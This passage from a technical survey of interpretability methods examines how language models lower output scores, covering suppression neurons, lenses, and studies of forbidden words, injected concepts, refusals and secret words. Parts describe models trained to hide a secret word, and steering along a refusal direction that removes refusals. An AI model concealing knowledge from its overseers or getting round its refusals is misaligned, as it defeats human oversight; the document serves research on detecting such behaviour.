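Kurtosis is high when a neuron's effects on a few tokens are far from its effects on the rest. Skew shows the direction of these outlying effects. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but skew is positive for prediction neurons, which strongly raise a small set of tokens, and negative for suppression neurons, which strongly lower a small set.

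A neuron that lowers 100 tokens by 1 in a vocabulary of 50,000, and leaves the rest unchanged, has a kurtosis of about 498 and a skew of about −22. If it raised those tokens by 1 instead, only the sign of the skew would change. A neuron that raises half the vocabulary by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 has a kurtosis of 1 and no skew. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons that split the vocabulary this way partition neurons. One of their examples raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

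The suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found often act on recognisable groups of tokens. One suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another suppresses the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years. In five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random weights, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, but suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them in the final layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the models first promote candidate tokens and then use suppression neurons to sharpen or calibrate the result.

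The researchers found that the suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token did belong to the set they lower. For example, a neuron that suppresses years tends to be active when a year is coming. They propose that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that they work together with prediction neurons for the same tokens to give a better-calibrated estimate. A negative write can therefore be a sign that an output is a serious candidate, rather than evidence against it.

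The classification depends only on the weights. It identifies negative writes if the neuron's activation is positive, but it doesn't show that removing the neuron would make the tokens more likely.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "suppression" in yet another way in *Structural Inference*. They varied a component's weights slightly around their trained values in a small two-layer transformer. If changes that improved the model overall tended to make a particular next token less likely, they counted the component as suppressing that token in that context. This is a statistical relationship between changes in weights, and it requires neither a negative write nor an ablation. Their preliminary comparison found no simple relation between this measure and suppression neurons.

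### Neurons that write their vector in reverse

The sign of a neuron's output vector is a reliable guide in GPT-2 because its activations are never very negative. GPT-2 uses GELU, whose lowest value is about −0.17. Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use gated neurons instead. For an input x, a common version calculates

activation = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

SiLU(z) is z / (1 + exp(−z)). Like GELU, it brings large negative numbers close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign. If the gate is open and the second factor is negative, the activation is negative and can be large in magnitude, so the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector.

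A gated neuron in the earlier toy model could have the output vector (0, −1). Judging by its weights alone, it seems to suppress B. An activation of 2 adds (0, −2), the update that lowered B, but an activation of −2 adds (0, 2), which raises B by 2.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (layer 28, neuron 2760) that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Negating that vector before reading it therefore shows an output that the neuron makes more likely, and it would be wrong to call that output suppressed.

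Negative activations seem to matter widely. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B influence later computation mostly when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) treats a neuron's positive and negative sides as separate units, called poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function.

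Researchers disagree about whether neurons make language models easy to understand. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues used a single model to measure how few neurons matter at once. In tests on 23 models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. This dispute is about how many neurons one has to examine, and the sign of each neuron's activation matters whatever that number is.

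Even the small negative values of ungated neurons can carry information. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2026) finds that negative pre-activations, the values below zero that enter GELU or SiLU, help a small group of neurons distinguish between similar inputs. Many earlier analyses treated these values as uninformative.

The safest way to handle both positive and negative activations is to read the neuron's update on a given input, which is its activation multiplied by its output vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in these terms. The update already includes the activation's sign, so negating it reveals the outputs that the neuron lowers on that input. Negating the output vector alone does this only when the activation is positive.

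### Suppression that leaves no negative write

A component can make an output less likely without lowering its logit directly. It may stop another component from promoting the output, raise a competing output's logit, or change the normalisation. In these cases, the suppressed output does not rank at the top when the component's update is negated and decoded.

In the names task, four heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention away from "John", the name that appears twice, so the name movers promote "Mary" instead. When they patched the four heads' influence on the name movers, attention shifted back towards "John" and the gap between the two names' scores shrank. The score for "John" stays low because the name movers don't raise it, so no head has to subtract from it.

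Wang and colleagues showed how much the model depends on this repetition signal by adding a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day." The average gap between the two names fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases. When the added sentence repeated the other name instead, this happened in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra text itself did not cause the errors.

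A component can also switch off a promoter. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, and in GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that push a head's attention onto the start-of-text position. The median head's output from that position is about one-nineteenth the size of its output from other tokens, so this shift nearly silences the head. They confirmed the effect for one neuron in layer 4 by deleting its contribution to the input of a head in layer 5. The head then put less attention on the start of the text and produced a larger update. If the silenced head would have promoted a particular token, that token's score never rises, so there is no decline across layers to show that it was suppressed.

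The softmax can also cause suppression, because raising one output's logit lowers every other output's probability. If the update in the toy example were (2, 0) instead of (0, −2), the state would go from (2, 3) to (4, 3), and A's score would rise from 2 to 4 while B's stayed at 3. B's probability would still fall from 71.3% to 26.7%, almost as far as under the original update. Removing the new update would restore B's probability, so B is causally suppressed without any negative write. Negating the new update gives (−2, 0), which ranks C first, even though C was never a serious candidate.

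The final normalisation can also reduce the probability of a leading output. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 medium's last layer that has almost no direct effect on any logit but adds a long vector to the hidden state. The longer the state is before normalisation, the more LayerNorm shrinks the part that determines the scores. Fixing the neuron's activation at larger values made the prediction less certain but left the rank of the correct next token mostly the same. Similarly, halving all four final scores in the toy example lowers A's probability from 66.8% to 48.2% without changing the order.

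An empty or uninteresting list of negative writes therefore doesn't rule out suppression. Researchers who intervene on a component to look for an indirect route should record logits as well as probabilities, because an output's probability can fall even when its logit doesn't.

### Does a model build "not Y" or only lower Y?

Negation in language seems a natural place to look for suppression. Given a prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals in general and then lower the scores of amphibians, which *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) calls the suppression hypothesis. Under the paper's construction hypothesis, the model instead forms a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes other animals, such as mammals.

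The suppression hypothesis is plausible because negative name movers and copy suppression show that heads can lower the logits of tokens they attend to. Elhelo and Geva's analysis of head weights gave mixed evidence, since it found some heads that suppress the token they attend to and others that map words to their opposites.

Zhou and colleagues built 648 pairs of prompts from 162 questions. Each pair had an affirmative prompt and a version negated with a word such as "not" or "cannot", each with its own correct answer. The six open-weight models they tested gave the correct answer the higher logit on 91.8% to 96.5% of affirmative prompts, but on only 45.2% to 57.6% of negated ones. A typical error was completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

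Adding the negation still shifted the gap between the two answers in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, though often not far enough. Some attention heads in later layers were still promoting the affirmative answer. The researchers disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards by letting the last position attend only to itself and the first token. With the best starting layer for each model, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. When a model fails on a negated prompt, it may have lowered "bird" in its middle layers and then raised it again. Negating the last hidden state would not reveal the earlier suppression, because "bird" would be near the bottom of the resulting ranking.

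To study how negation works, the researchers focused on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Disabling attention in a small window of layers around layer 14 in Llama sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, which showed that the heads there were essential. Path patching with outputs from the affirmative prompts also pointed to the middle layers. The researchers then projected the attention updates from layers 10 to 18 onto the vocabulary and examined the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Another language model judged whether these tokens were related to "not Y" or to Y.

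In Llama, the top ten tokens included at least one related to "not Y" in at least one layer for more than 80% of examples. For "not gas" these updates promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". The tokens with the lowest scores included at least one related to Y for more than 30% of examples. When Y was "Europe", they included "Europeans" and "europe". Both counts peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction contributes more.

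There is good evidence that both mechanisms exist, but their ranking is less certain, because the counts measure how often a recognisable word appears, not how much each mechanism changes the gap between the answers. One update that strongly lowers "gas" could matter more than several that slightly raise words like "solid". The interventions can't settle the ranking either, because disabling or replacing an attention update removes both its promoting and its lowering effects. A more direct test would remove only the part of the update that lowers the affirmative answer, then only the part that raises the negated one, and compare the results.

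Zhou and colleagues offer some further support for construction. They examined later feed-forward layers with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into a limited number of learned features. They checked about 20 examples by hand and, in 8 of them, found interpretable features that promoted suitable answers. One feature promoted "Windows" after a prompt about operating systems that are not open source. The tokens whose scores the features lowered were mostly uninterpretable. This fits the view that the model promotes more than it suppresses, but suppression may also be harder to read from a list of tokens.

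Construction can also make Y less likely without lowering its logit. For example, raising the logit of "solid" lowers the probability of "gas" through the softmax, so a drop in that probability fits either hypothesis. The study covers only negation with an explicit word such as "not", and models may handle words like "unhappy" or "seldom" differently.

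## Suppressed answers tracked across layers in language models

Several studies have tracked answers that a language model seems to work out but then fails to give. They detect these answers with the ordinary logit lens, classifiers trained on hidden states, or the model's final scores, and none negates the hidden state.

### A forbidden word that rises and then falls

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". Each prompt came in two versions, with and without an instruction not to use that word. The model used the forbidden word more often when the word's probability without the instruction was higher. It did so in 5% of samples when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more.

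*Semantic Gravity Wells* counts a prompt as a failure if the model's top-choice answer under the instruction contains the forbidden word, which gave 624 failures and 1,876 successes. On the logit lens, the word's probability stays near zero through layer 21 of the model's 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. It then climbs. With the instruction in place, successes peak near layer 25 and fall, while failures keep rising. For prompts where the model strongly favoured the word, the averages were:

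| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability without the instruction | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Final probability with the instruction | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Last attention layer's contribution to the word's logit, with the instruction | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Last feed-forward layer's contribution, with the instruction | +9.7 | +12.4 |

The probabilities are for the word's first token, which permitted words can share.

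In successes, the last layer's two contributions to the word's logit add up to +8.5, yet the word's probability falls over the last layers. This is possible because the last layer may raise all logits together, or raise those of the permitted answers by more. A contribution to one raw logit isn't enough to tell which happened, for the same reason that the sign of a raw logit means nothing. Comparing it with the contribution to the logit of the answer the model gave would be more informative.

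The study also used activation patching on 250 prompts to test causation. For one layer at a time, it replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the state from the run without the instruction, then let the later layers continue. Patching at any layer up to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. Patching after the last layer raised the probability in successes by 0.38. This increase follows by construction, because only the output head remains and the patch restores the prediction the model makes without the instruction.

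Replacing the state at layer 25 raised the word's probability by at most 0.07, even though the replacement came from a run without the instruction. Layers 26 and 27 must therefore have lowered the word's probability again, using information about the instruction from earlier positions. This is good evidence that the last two layers causally suppress the word, and it fits the peak on the lens. It doesn't identify the heads or neurons responsible, and replacing a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10.

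In failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had made the late hidden state favour the word more. Forbidding a word by name can evidently make the model more likely to say it. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. These results come from one model and one-word answers.

### A letter count that the output gets wrong

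*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes a similar claim about counting letters. The researchers gave Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answers were evenly split among 1, 2 and 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

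To find out whether the models encoded the right count anyway, the researchers trained probes, simple linear classifiers that predict the count from a hidden state. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers on words they had not seen in training, and they also worked when the model's answer was wrong. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy was lower, staying below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B.

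Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) stress in *What do your logits know?* that a probe, like the logit lens, shows what information a hidden state holds, not whether the model uses it. The probe results alone therefore don't establish that these models "compute" the right count and then discard it.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* bases its evidence for late suppression on the logit lens, which it uses to track the probability of the answer the model gave minus the probability of the right one, on about 100 wrong answers per model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feed-forward layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last attention heads by 9 and the last feed-forward layer by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward layer caused nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points.

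The gap also widens when a wrong answer gains probability and the right one doesn't change. Suppose "1" rises from 40% to 60%, "3" falls from 30% to 10%, and the right answer, "2", stays at 30%. The gap grows by 20 points without any loss for "2". The choice of examples also guarantees that the gap ends up positive, since the model got all of them wrong.

The researchers ran activation patching, and one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the score away from the right count by 10% to 15% of the effect they were trying to restore. But they kept only prompts where the model scored the right count above the average of the competing answers, while the lens results come from prompts it got wrong. The patching therefore doesn't show that removing the last feed-forward layer would recover the right count on those prompts.

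Negating the last hidden state would help little here. The top candidates are nearly always "1", "2" and "3", so the right count stays near the top of the ordinary ranking even when the model answers wrongly, and near the bottom of the negated one. Negating the last feed-forward layer's update would be more useful, because it could show whether that layer lowers the logit of "2" or only raises that of "1", which the probability gap can't show.

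### An injected concept that the model denies noticing

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the original concept injection experiments, in which researchers add a vector that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. According to that paper, the main puzzle is how the model detects the injection at all, since its training included no injections. Naming the concept after detecting the injection is less surprising, because the added vector already steers the model's text towards that concept.

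In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added the vector in layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while the model processed an opening exchange, then removed it before asking the question. With no further explanation, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a transformer might access its earlier states and cited research on the subject, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

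The logit lens shows a much larger effect inside the model. After an injection, "yes" begins to appear around layer 48 of 64 and approaches 100% around layers 58 to 62. It then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. Smaller replications on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also found a late drop.

The researchers checked whether injection simply makes the model say "yes" more often. On questions with an obvious answer, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 25.8 points, so injection may also sway answers the model is unsure about.

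They also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, the choice carried 1.66 bits of information about the true concept, out of a possible 3.17. This information also peaked just before the final layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this result may show only that the injected concept persists in the model, not that the model recognises it as an injection.

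Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar late drop in the much larger Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. For trials in which the model answered "no", they divided the lens probability of "yes" by that of "no". In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Even after such an increase, "yes" can still be much less likely than "no". For example, a thousandfold increase would raise a ratio of one in a million to only one in a thousand.

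On ordinary questions whose answer is "no", injection lowered the ratio, which is evidence against a general push towards "yes". Other controls ruled this out less clearly. At one injection setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, though it reported an injected thought more often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably identify what. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time.

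Neither group intervened on the layers where "yes" becomes less likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest the drop could come from later training that discourages unusual claims, patterns in the original training text, or a cautious default on unfamiliar questions, but they tested none of these.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a causal pathway. Some features in late layers promote "No" by default, and an injected concept activates earlier features that switch off these late ones. The pathway is absent from the base model (the version before post-training). Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe it as a plausible counterpart to the late drop, but they did not test whether the same features explain their own results.

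If Qwen has a similar pathway, "yes" may lose only because late features raise the logit of "no", without any component lowering the logit of "yes". Negating those features' updates would then not reveal "yes".

### Survey answers behind a refusal

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues asked whether models that refuse a sensitive question still hold an accurate answer. They tested 26 models on 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. Their main results concern 29 questions on topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence.

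When a model refused, the researchers took its final scores for the first token of the response, kept only the valid answer options, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. They then compared the average of this distribution with the survey average:

accuracy = 1 − |model's value − survey average| / range of the answer scale

The hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, and the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. Reading the hidden answers requires no intermediate layer, because the information is in the ordinary final logits, ranked below the words of the refusal. Final logits can also hold extra information when a model doesn't refuse. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models whether an object was in a picture, and could often use the highest final logits to recover properties of the object that the question had not mentioned.

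The advantage of the hidden answers is small and somewhat fragile. The gap between refusals and answers to the same question was 0.025, and it disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. When the researchers reversed the labels of the answer options for one model, the score for a single question changed by 0.147 on average, about six times the gap, so they draw conclusions only about averages over many questions.

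They also report that cultural knowledge enters early and is "inverted" late. In seven safety-trained models, they used probes to predict differences between countries. The probes' R², the share of the variation they explain, was between 0.06 and 0.14 in layers 2 and 3 but negative in layers 28 to 32. A negative R² means that a probe does worse than always guessing the average, which can happen just because it overfitted its training data. If the researchers trained a new probe at each layer, a reversed signal should still give a positive R², because the probe could learn the opposite sign. They had no base model for comparison, so they call the link to safety training suggestive.

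The logit lens evidence is also indirect. In Tulu-3-8B, the average digit predicted for sensitive questions fell furthest below the average for moderately sensitive ones at layer 17, where the difference was 0.349. The two groups contain different questions with different true answers, so this difference alone isn't evidence of suppression.

Two interventions changed the text that models generated:

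- **Changing a refusal direction:** In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers added or subtracted a direction in the hidden state associated with refusal. On 20 items, the model normally refused 15%. Adding the direction raised this to 100%, and subtracting enough of it lowered the rate to 0%. The evidence that subtraction releases an answer therefore rests on three items.
- **Patching between countries:** For 48 pairs drawn from eight questions, Tulu-3-8B-DPO answered for one country and refused for another. Copying its internal activations from the answered case into the refused one turned 42 refusals into answers. The reverse turned only seven answers into refusals.

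The patching shows that a change inside the network can switch off a refusal, but not that the model already had an accurate answer for the refused country, because the copied activations came from a question about a different country. A control suggests that refusals are easy to disrupt. Removing the refusal direction at layer 17 of Tulu-3-8B-DPO eliminated every refusal, but removing random directions still eliminated about 88% of them.

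A negated reading would be misleading here. In one of the paper's examples, the hidden distribution gives "No" 88%, and 84% of survey respondents also said "No". With only two options and no output bias, negating the last hidden state swaps their shares, so "Yes" would get 88% and be mistaken for the suppressed answer.

### Secret words

In the studies described so far, researchers had to infer what the model might be holding back. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) instead studied models whose secrets they knew. They trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo, in which each version gave hints about its own secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to work it out from the hints.

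Under the logit lens, the secret word often had a high probability in the middle-to-late layers. For the model whose word was "smile", the probability peaked around layers 30 to 37. To recover unknown words, the researchers averaged the lens probabilities at layer 32 over the whole response, excluded tokens the model had actually written, and took the highest-ranked remaining tokens as guesses. For 35% of the models, the top guess was right for at least one of ten prompts. With five guesses per prompt, this rose to 75%. Another language model that only read the hints reached 95% with one guess.

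A later benchmark, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data. Small, specialised datasets can bias a model's hidden states towards the secret everywhere, which makes the secret unrealistically easy to read. The first study describes no such step, so its success rates may be too high.

With the corrected models, lens readings still helped a smaller model guess the secret from ordinary conversations. Readings from the model before its secret-word training did not help, so the useful signal came from that training. The lens was of little use when someone asked for the word directly, because the model could refuse without representing the word.

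A mid-layer peak doesn't establish that later layers suppress the secret word. The word may be prominent because it is the topic of the hint the model is writing, and later layers may turn that topic into the next word of the sentence. Better evidence of suppression comes from starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret is:". This revealed more than 90% of the secrets in models trained to hide the user's gender or a coded instruction, but worked less well for secret words. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the difference to training that strongly suppresses the English word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results. These tests measure behaviour and don't identify a component that makes the word less likely.

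*Diff Mining* suggests a way to measure the suppression more directly. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run a model and its fine-tuned version on the same text and subtract their logits. For token v,

change in v = logit after fine-tuning − logit before fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show which tokens the training raises most often. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the score for "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts from ordinary web text. Negating the difference would put the tokens that training lowered most at the top, and in a secret-word model the secret word should be a strong candidate. Each token in this list would be scored relative to the same model before training, a baseline that a negated hidden state lacks.

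Newer tools translate internal activations into sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one such tool produced terms related to the secret-word game, such as "secret word" or "hint", for every version of Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B trained to play it. These terms identify the game but not the word the model is hiding.

### Where to look for the missing answer

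In the studies of forbidden words, injected concepts and secret words, the answer reaches a high probability on the ordinary logit lens before the final layers. In the letter-counting study, probes provide the evidence that the answer is encoded early, and in the survey study the answer can still be read from the final scores. None of these studies gives a reason to expect that negating the last hidden state would put the missing answer at the top.

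A suppressed token can still rank near the bottom of an exactly reversed list. Because probabilities add up to 1, at most 1/p tokens can have a probability of p or more. A token with a probability of 0.3%, like "yes" after an injection without further explanation, can therefore rank no lower than 333rd in the original list. In a vocabulary of 50,000, at least 49,667 tokens would come before it in the reversed list. To enter the top ten there, it would have to become one of the ten least likely tokens in the vocabulary. None of the studies reports a token falling that low.

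It would be more useful to rank the whole vocabulary by how far each token's score drops from an earlier layer to the last, as in the example with outputs A to D. With a real model, one should first subtract each layer's average logit.

This would add a comparison with other candidates, which the studies mostly lack because they track answers chosen in advance. Suppose the relative score of "beans" falls by 6 between layer 25 and the end. If most other early candidates also fall by about 6, the model may just be settling on its final choice. If they fall by only 1, the late layers are lowering "beans" in particular. For a letter count that the model gets wrong, the same comparison would show whether the correct digit's score falls more than those of the other digits it didn't choose.

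Researchers should choose the earlier layer before looking at the answer's curve, for example by using a separate set of prompts. Picking the layer where the answer peaks exaggerates the drop, since even a score that fluctuates at random will usually be lower at the end than at its highest point.

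## When a low score misleads, and checks inside the model

An output can rank first in a negated reading even though no component lowered its score. Some outputs score low on every input, some have unusually long rows in the unembedding matrix, and some have rows that merely point away from the row of an output the model is promoting. In early layers, the output head's reading of the state may be entirely wrong. Better baselines and lenses correct much of this, but only an intervention on the running model can establish that a component suppressed the output.

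### Outputs that score low on every input

Training itself pushes some outputs to the bottom of the ranking. In a model whose unembedding matrix is separate from its input embeddings, a plain training step at one position changes output i's row, w_i, by

change in w_i = η · (y_i − p_i) · x

Here x is the normalised final state, p_i is the probability the model gave to output i, and η is the step size. y_i is 1 if i was the correct output and 0 otherwise. For an output that never occurs in the training text, y_i is always 0, so every step moves its row slightly away from the current state. The row ends up pointing away from the states the model usually produces. Such outputs therefore take up many of the top places in a negated reading, whatever the input.

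Common tokens, by contrast, have an advantage in the ordinary logit lens. In a 2026 experiment on GPT-2 small, the fixed score that the output head gives each token had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. Removing the fixed scores lowered the median rank of the model's top prediction from 43 to 910 in the logit lens reading of the earliest layer. Much of the apparent early prediction therefore came from a bias toward common tokens.

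The logit lens can also favour certain tokens more than the full model does. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens's average probabilities over a large dataset differed from the model's own averages by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. If the lens underrates a token on every input, that token will always look suppressed.

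The remedy is to compare each output with itself on other inputs. Let r_i be output i's relative score, meaning its logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Its z-score is

z_i = (r_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of r_i over a reference set of inputs, read at the same layer. In this example, a negated reading would rank the rare token above "dog", but only the score for "dog" is unusual:

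| | Rare token | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Relative score on this input | −8.2 | −4 |
| Mean over the reference set | −8 | −1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 1 |
| z-score | −0.4 | −3 |

A fixed bias in the output head cancels because it is part of both r_i and μ_i. Negating the reference states as well as the state of interest flips the sign of every z-score without changing its magnitude, even if the head has biases.

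The reference set determines what the z-score can detect. It should contain similar positions, since the end of a question and the middle of a word favour different outputs regardless of the input. If a model lowers an insult's score on every input, the reference mean already includes that suppression, so the z-score will be close to zero. Detecting this requires a different baseline, such as the same model before fine-tuning.

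Low z-scores also occur by chance. If z-scores followed a normal distribution, about 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would fall below −3 on any input. A score of −3 is therefore much better evidence of suppression for a token chosen in advance than for one picked from the bottom of the list.

### Outputs with long rows

Doubling the length of an output's row doubles its logit, whether positive or negative, so outputs with long rows tend to appear at both ends of the list.

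Row length can have a large effect on how often an output gets a very low logit. Suppose the logits of two outputs are normally distributed across inputs with a mean of 0. The ordinary output has a standard deviation of 1, and the other, whose row is twice as long, has a standard deviation of 2. The ordinary output's logit falls below −3 on about 0.13% of inputs, while the other's does so on about 6.7%, roughly 50 times as often.

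*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* raises this problem for readings that show English words inside a model working in another language. English tokens may have longer rows because they are more common, which would put them among the top scores more often. The review suggests this but doesn't measure it.

Ranking outputs by the cosine of the angle between row and state removes the effect of length, but only after one has centred the rows. Adding the same vector to every row leaves the predictions unchanged, yet it changes every row's length and every cosine. Subtracting the average row, w̄, removes this ambiguity. With fixed biases left out,

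cosine_i = r_i / (length of x × length of (w_i − w̄))

The cosine can also mislead, because an output with a very short row can have a strongly negative cosine even when its logit is barely below average. The model's probabilities depend on the logit. An alternative is to keep the logits and compare each output only with others whose centred rows have a similar length.

The z-score already corrects for row length. Doubling the length of a centred row doubles r_i, μ_i and σ_i, so the z-score stays the same. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the length effect.

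### Outputs that oppose a promoted output

GPT-2 XL's unembedding matrix has 50,257 rows but only 1,600 dimensions, so the rows can't all be perpendicular. When a component promotes one output, it necessarily lowers every output whose row points partly the other way. "Tin" came first in the toy model's negated reading largely because its row points partly opposite to the row for "cat".

To see how much of a low score comes from such opposition, one can remove the promoted output's direction from the state and score the outputs again. If a is the promoted output's row, the remaining state is

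x′ = x − (x · a / a · a) a

Take the state (3, −1) and outputs A = (1, 0), C = (−0.8, 0.6) and E = (0, 1):

| | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the full state | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Score after removing A's direction | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |

C has the lowest score at first, but 2.4 of its 3 points come from opposing A. After A's direction is removed, E has the lowest score. If the model is promoting several outputs, one can remove all their directions together. The number of directions removed has to stay small, because removing 1,600 independent directions from a GPT-2 XL state would leave nothing to score.

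The correction only weakens the claim that a component targets C. C's score is still low, so the model is still unlikely to produce it. In some cases, there may be no answer to whether a component suppresses one token or promotes another. If a model places "yes" and "no" in exactly opposite directions, raising one and lowering the other are the same update.

### The tuned lens

All these corrections assume that the output head can decode the hidden state, which it often can't do in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens found no sensible predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. There is no reason to trust the lowest-ranked tokens in such layers more than the highest-ranked ones.

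The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned logits_l = W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l translates the state into the coordinates of the last layer. The vector b_l makes up for the average update from the later layers, which isn't zero. Training adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the reading, while the model stays fixed. In the original experiments, training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

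The resulting predictions were closer to the model's final output than those of the logit lens, and less biased towards particular tokens. The researchers also tested whether the tuned lens relies on information that the model uses. They found the directions that most affected the lens, removed them from the model's hidden states, and saw disproportionately large changes in the model's output.

If one negates h_l before the tuned lens's correction, the bias b_l keeps its sign. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that in roughly the first third of the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_l, which is the same for every input. Without b_l, the two lenses gave nearly identical readings. Negating h_l before the correction may therefore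 leave much of an early layer's token list unchanged, so that the same common tokens appear as both "promoted" and "suppressed".

Negating after the correction avoids that problem, but a more basic one remains because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output and can miss what the hidden state represents at the current layer. On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, before the other lenses had shown "Mars". If later layers reliably suppress an answer, a tuned lens can learn to give it a low score before the suppression happens, and its readings would then not show the score falling across layers.

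### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find what a state could lead the model to say later. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j states how much entry i of the final state changes for a tiny change in entry j of the earlier state. These sensitivities differ from input to input, so the lens uses their average:

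J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

J-lens logits_l = W_U · norm(J_l h_l)

The average is over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. Setting J_l to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

To test the J-lens, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On prompts that needed several steps of recall, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. J-lens readings from the first third of the network were still mostly noise.

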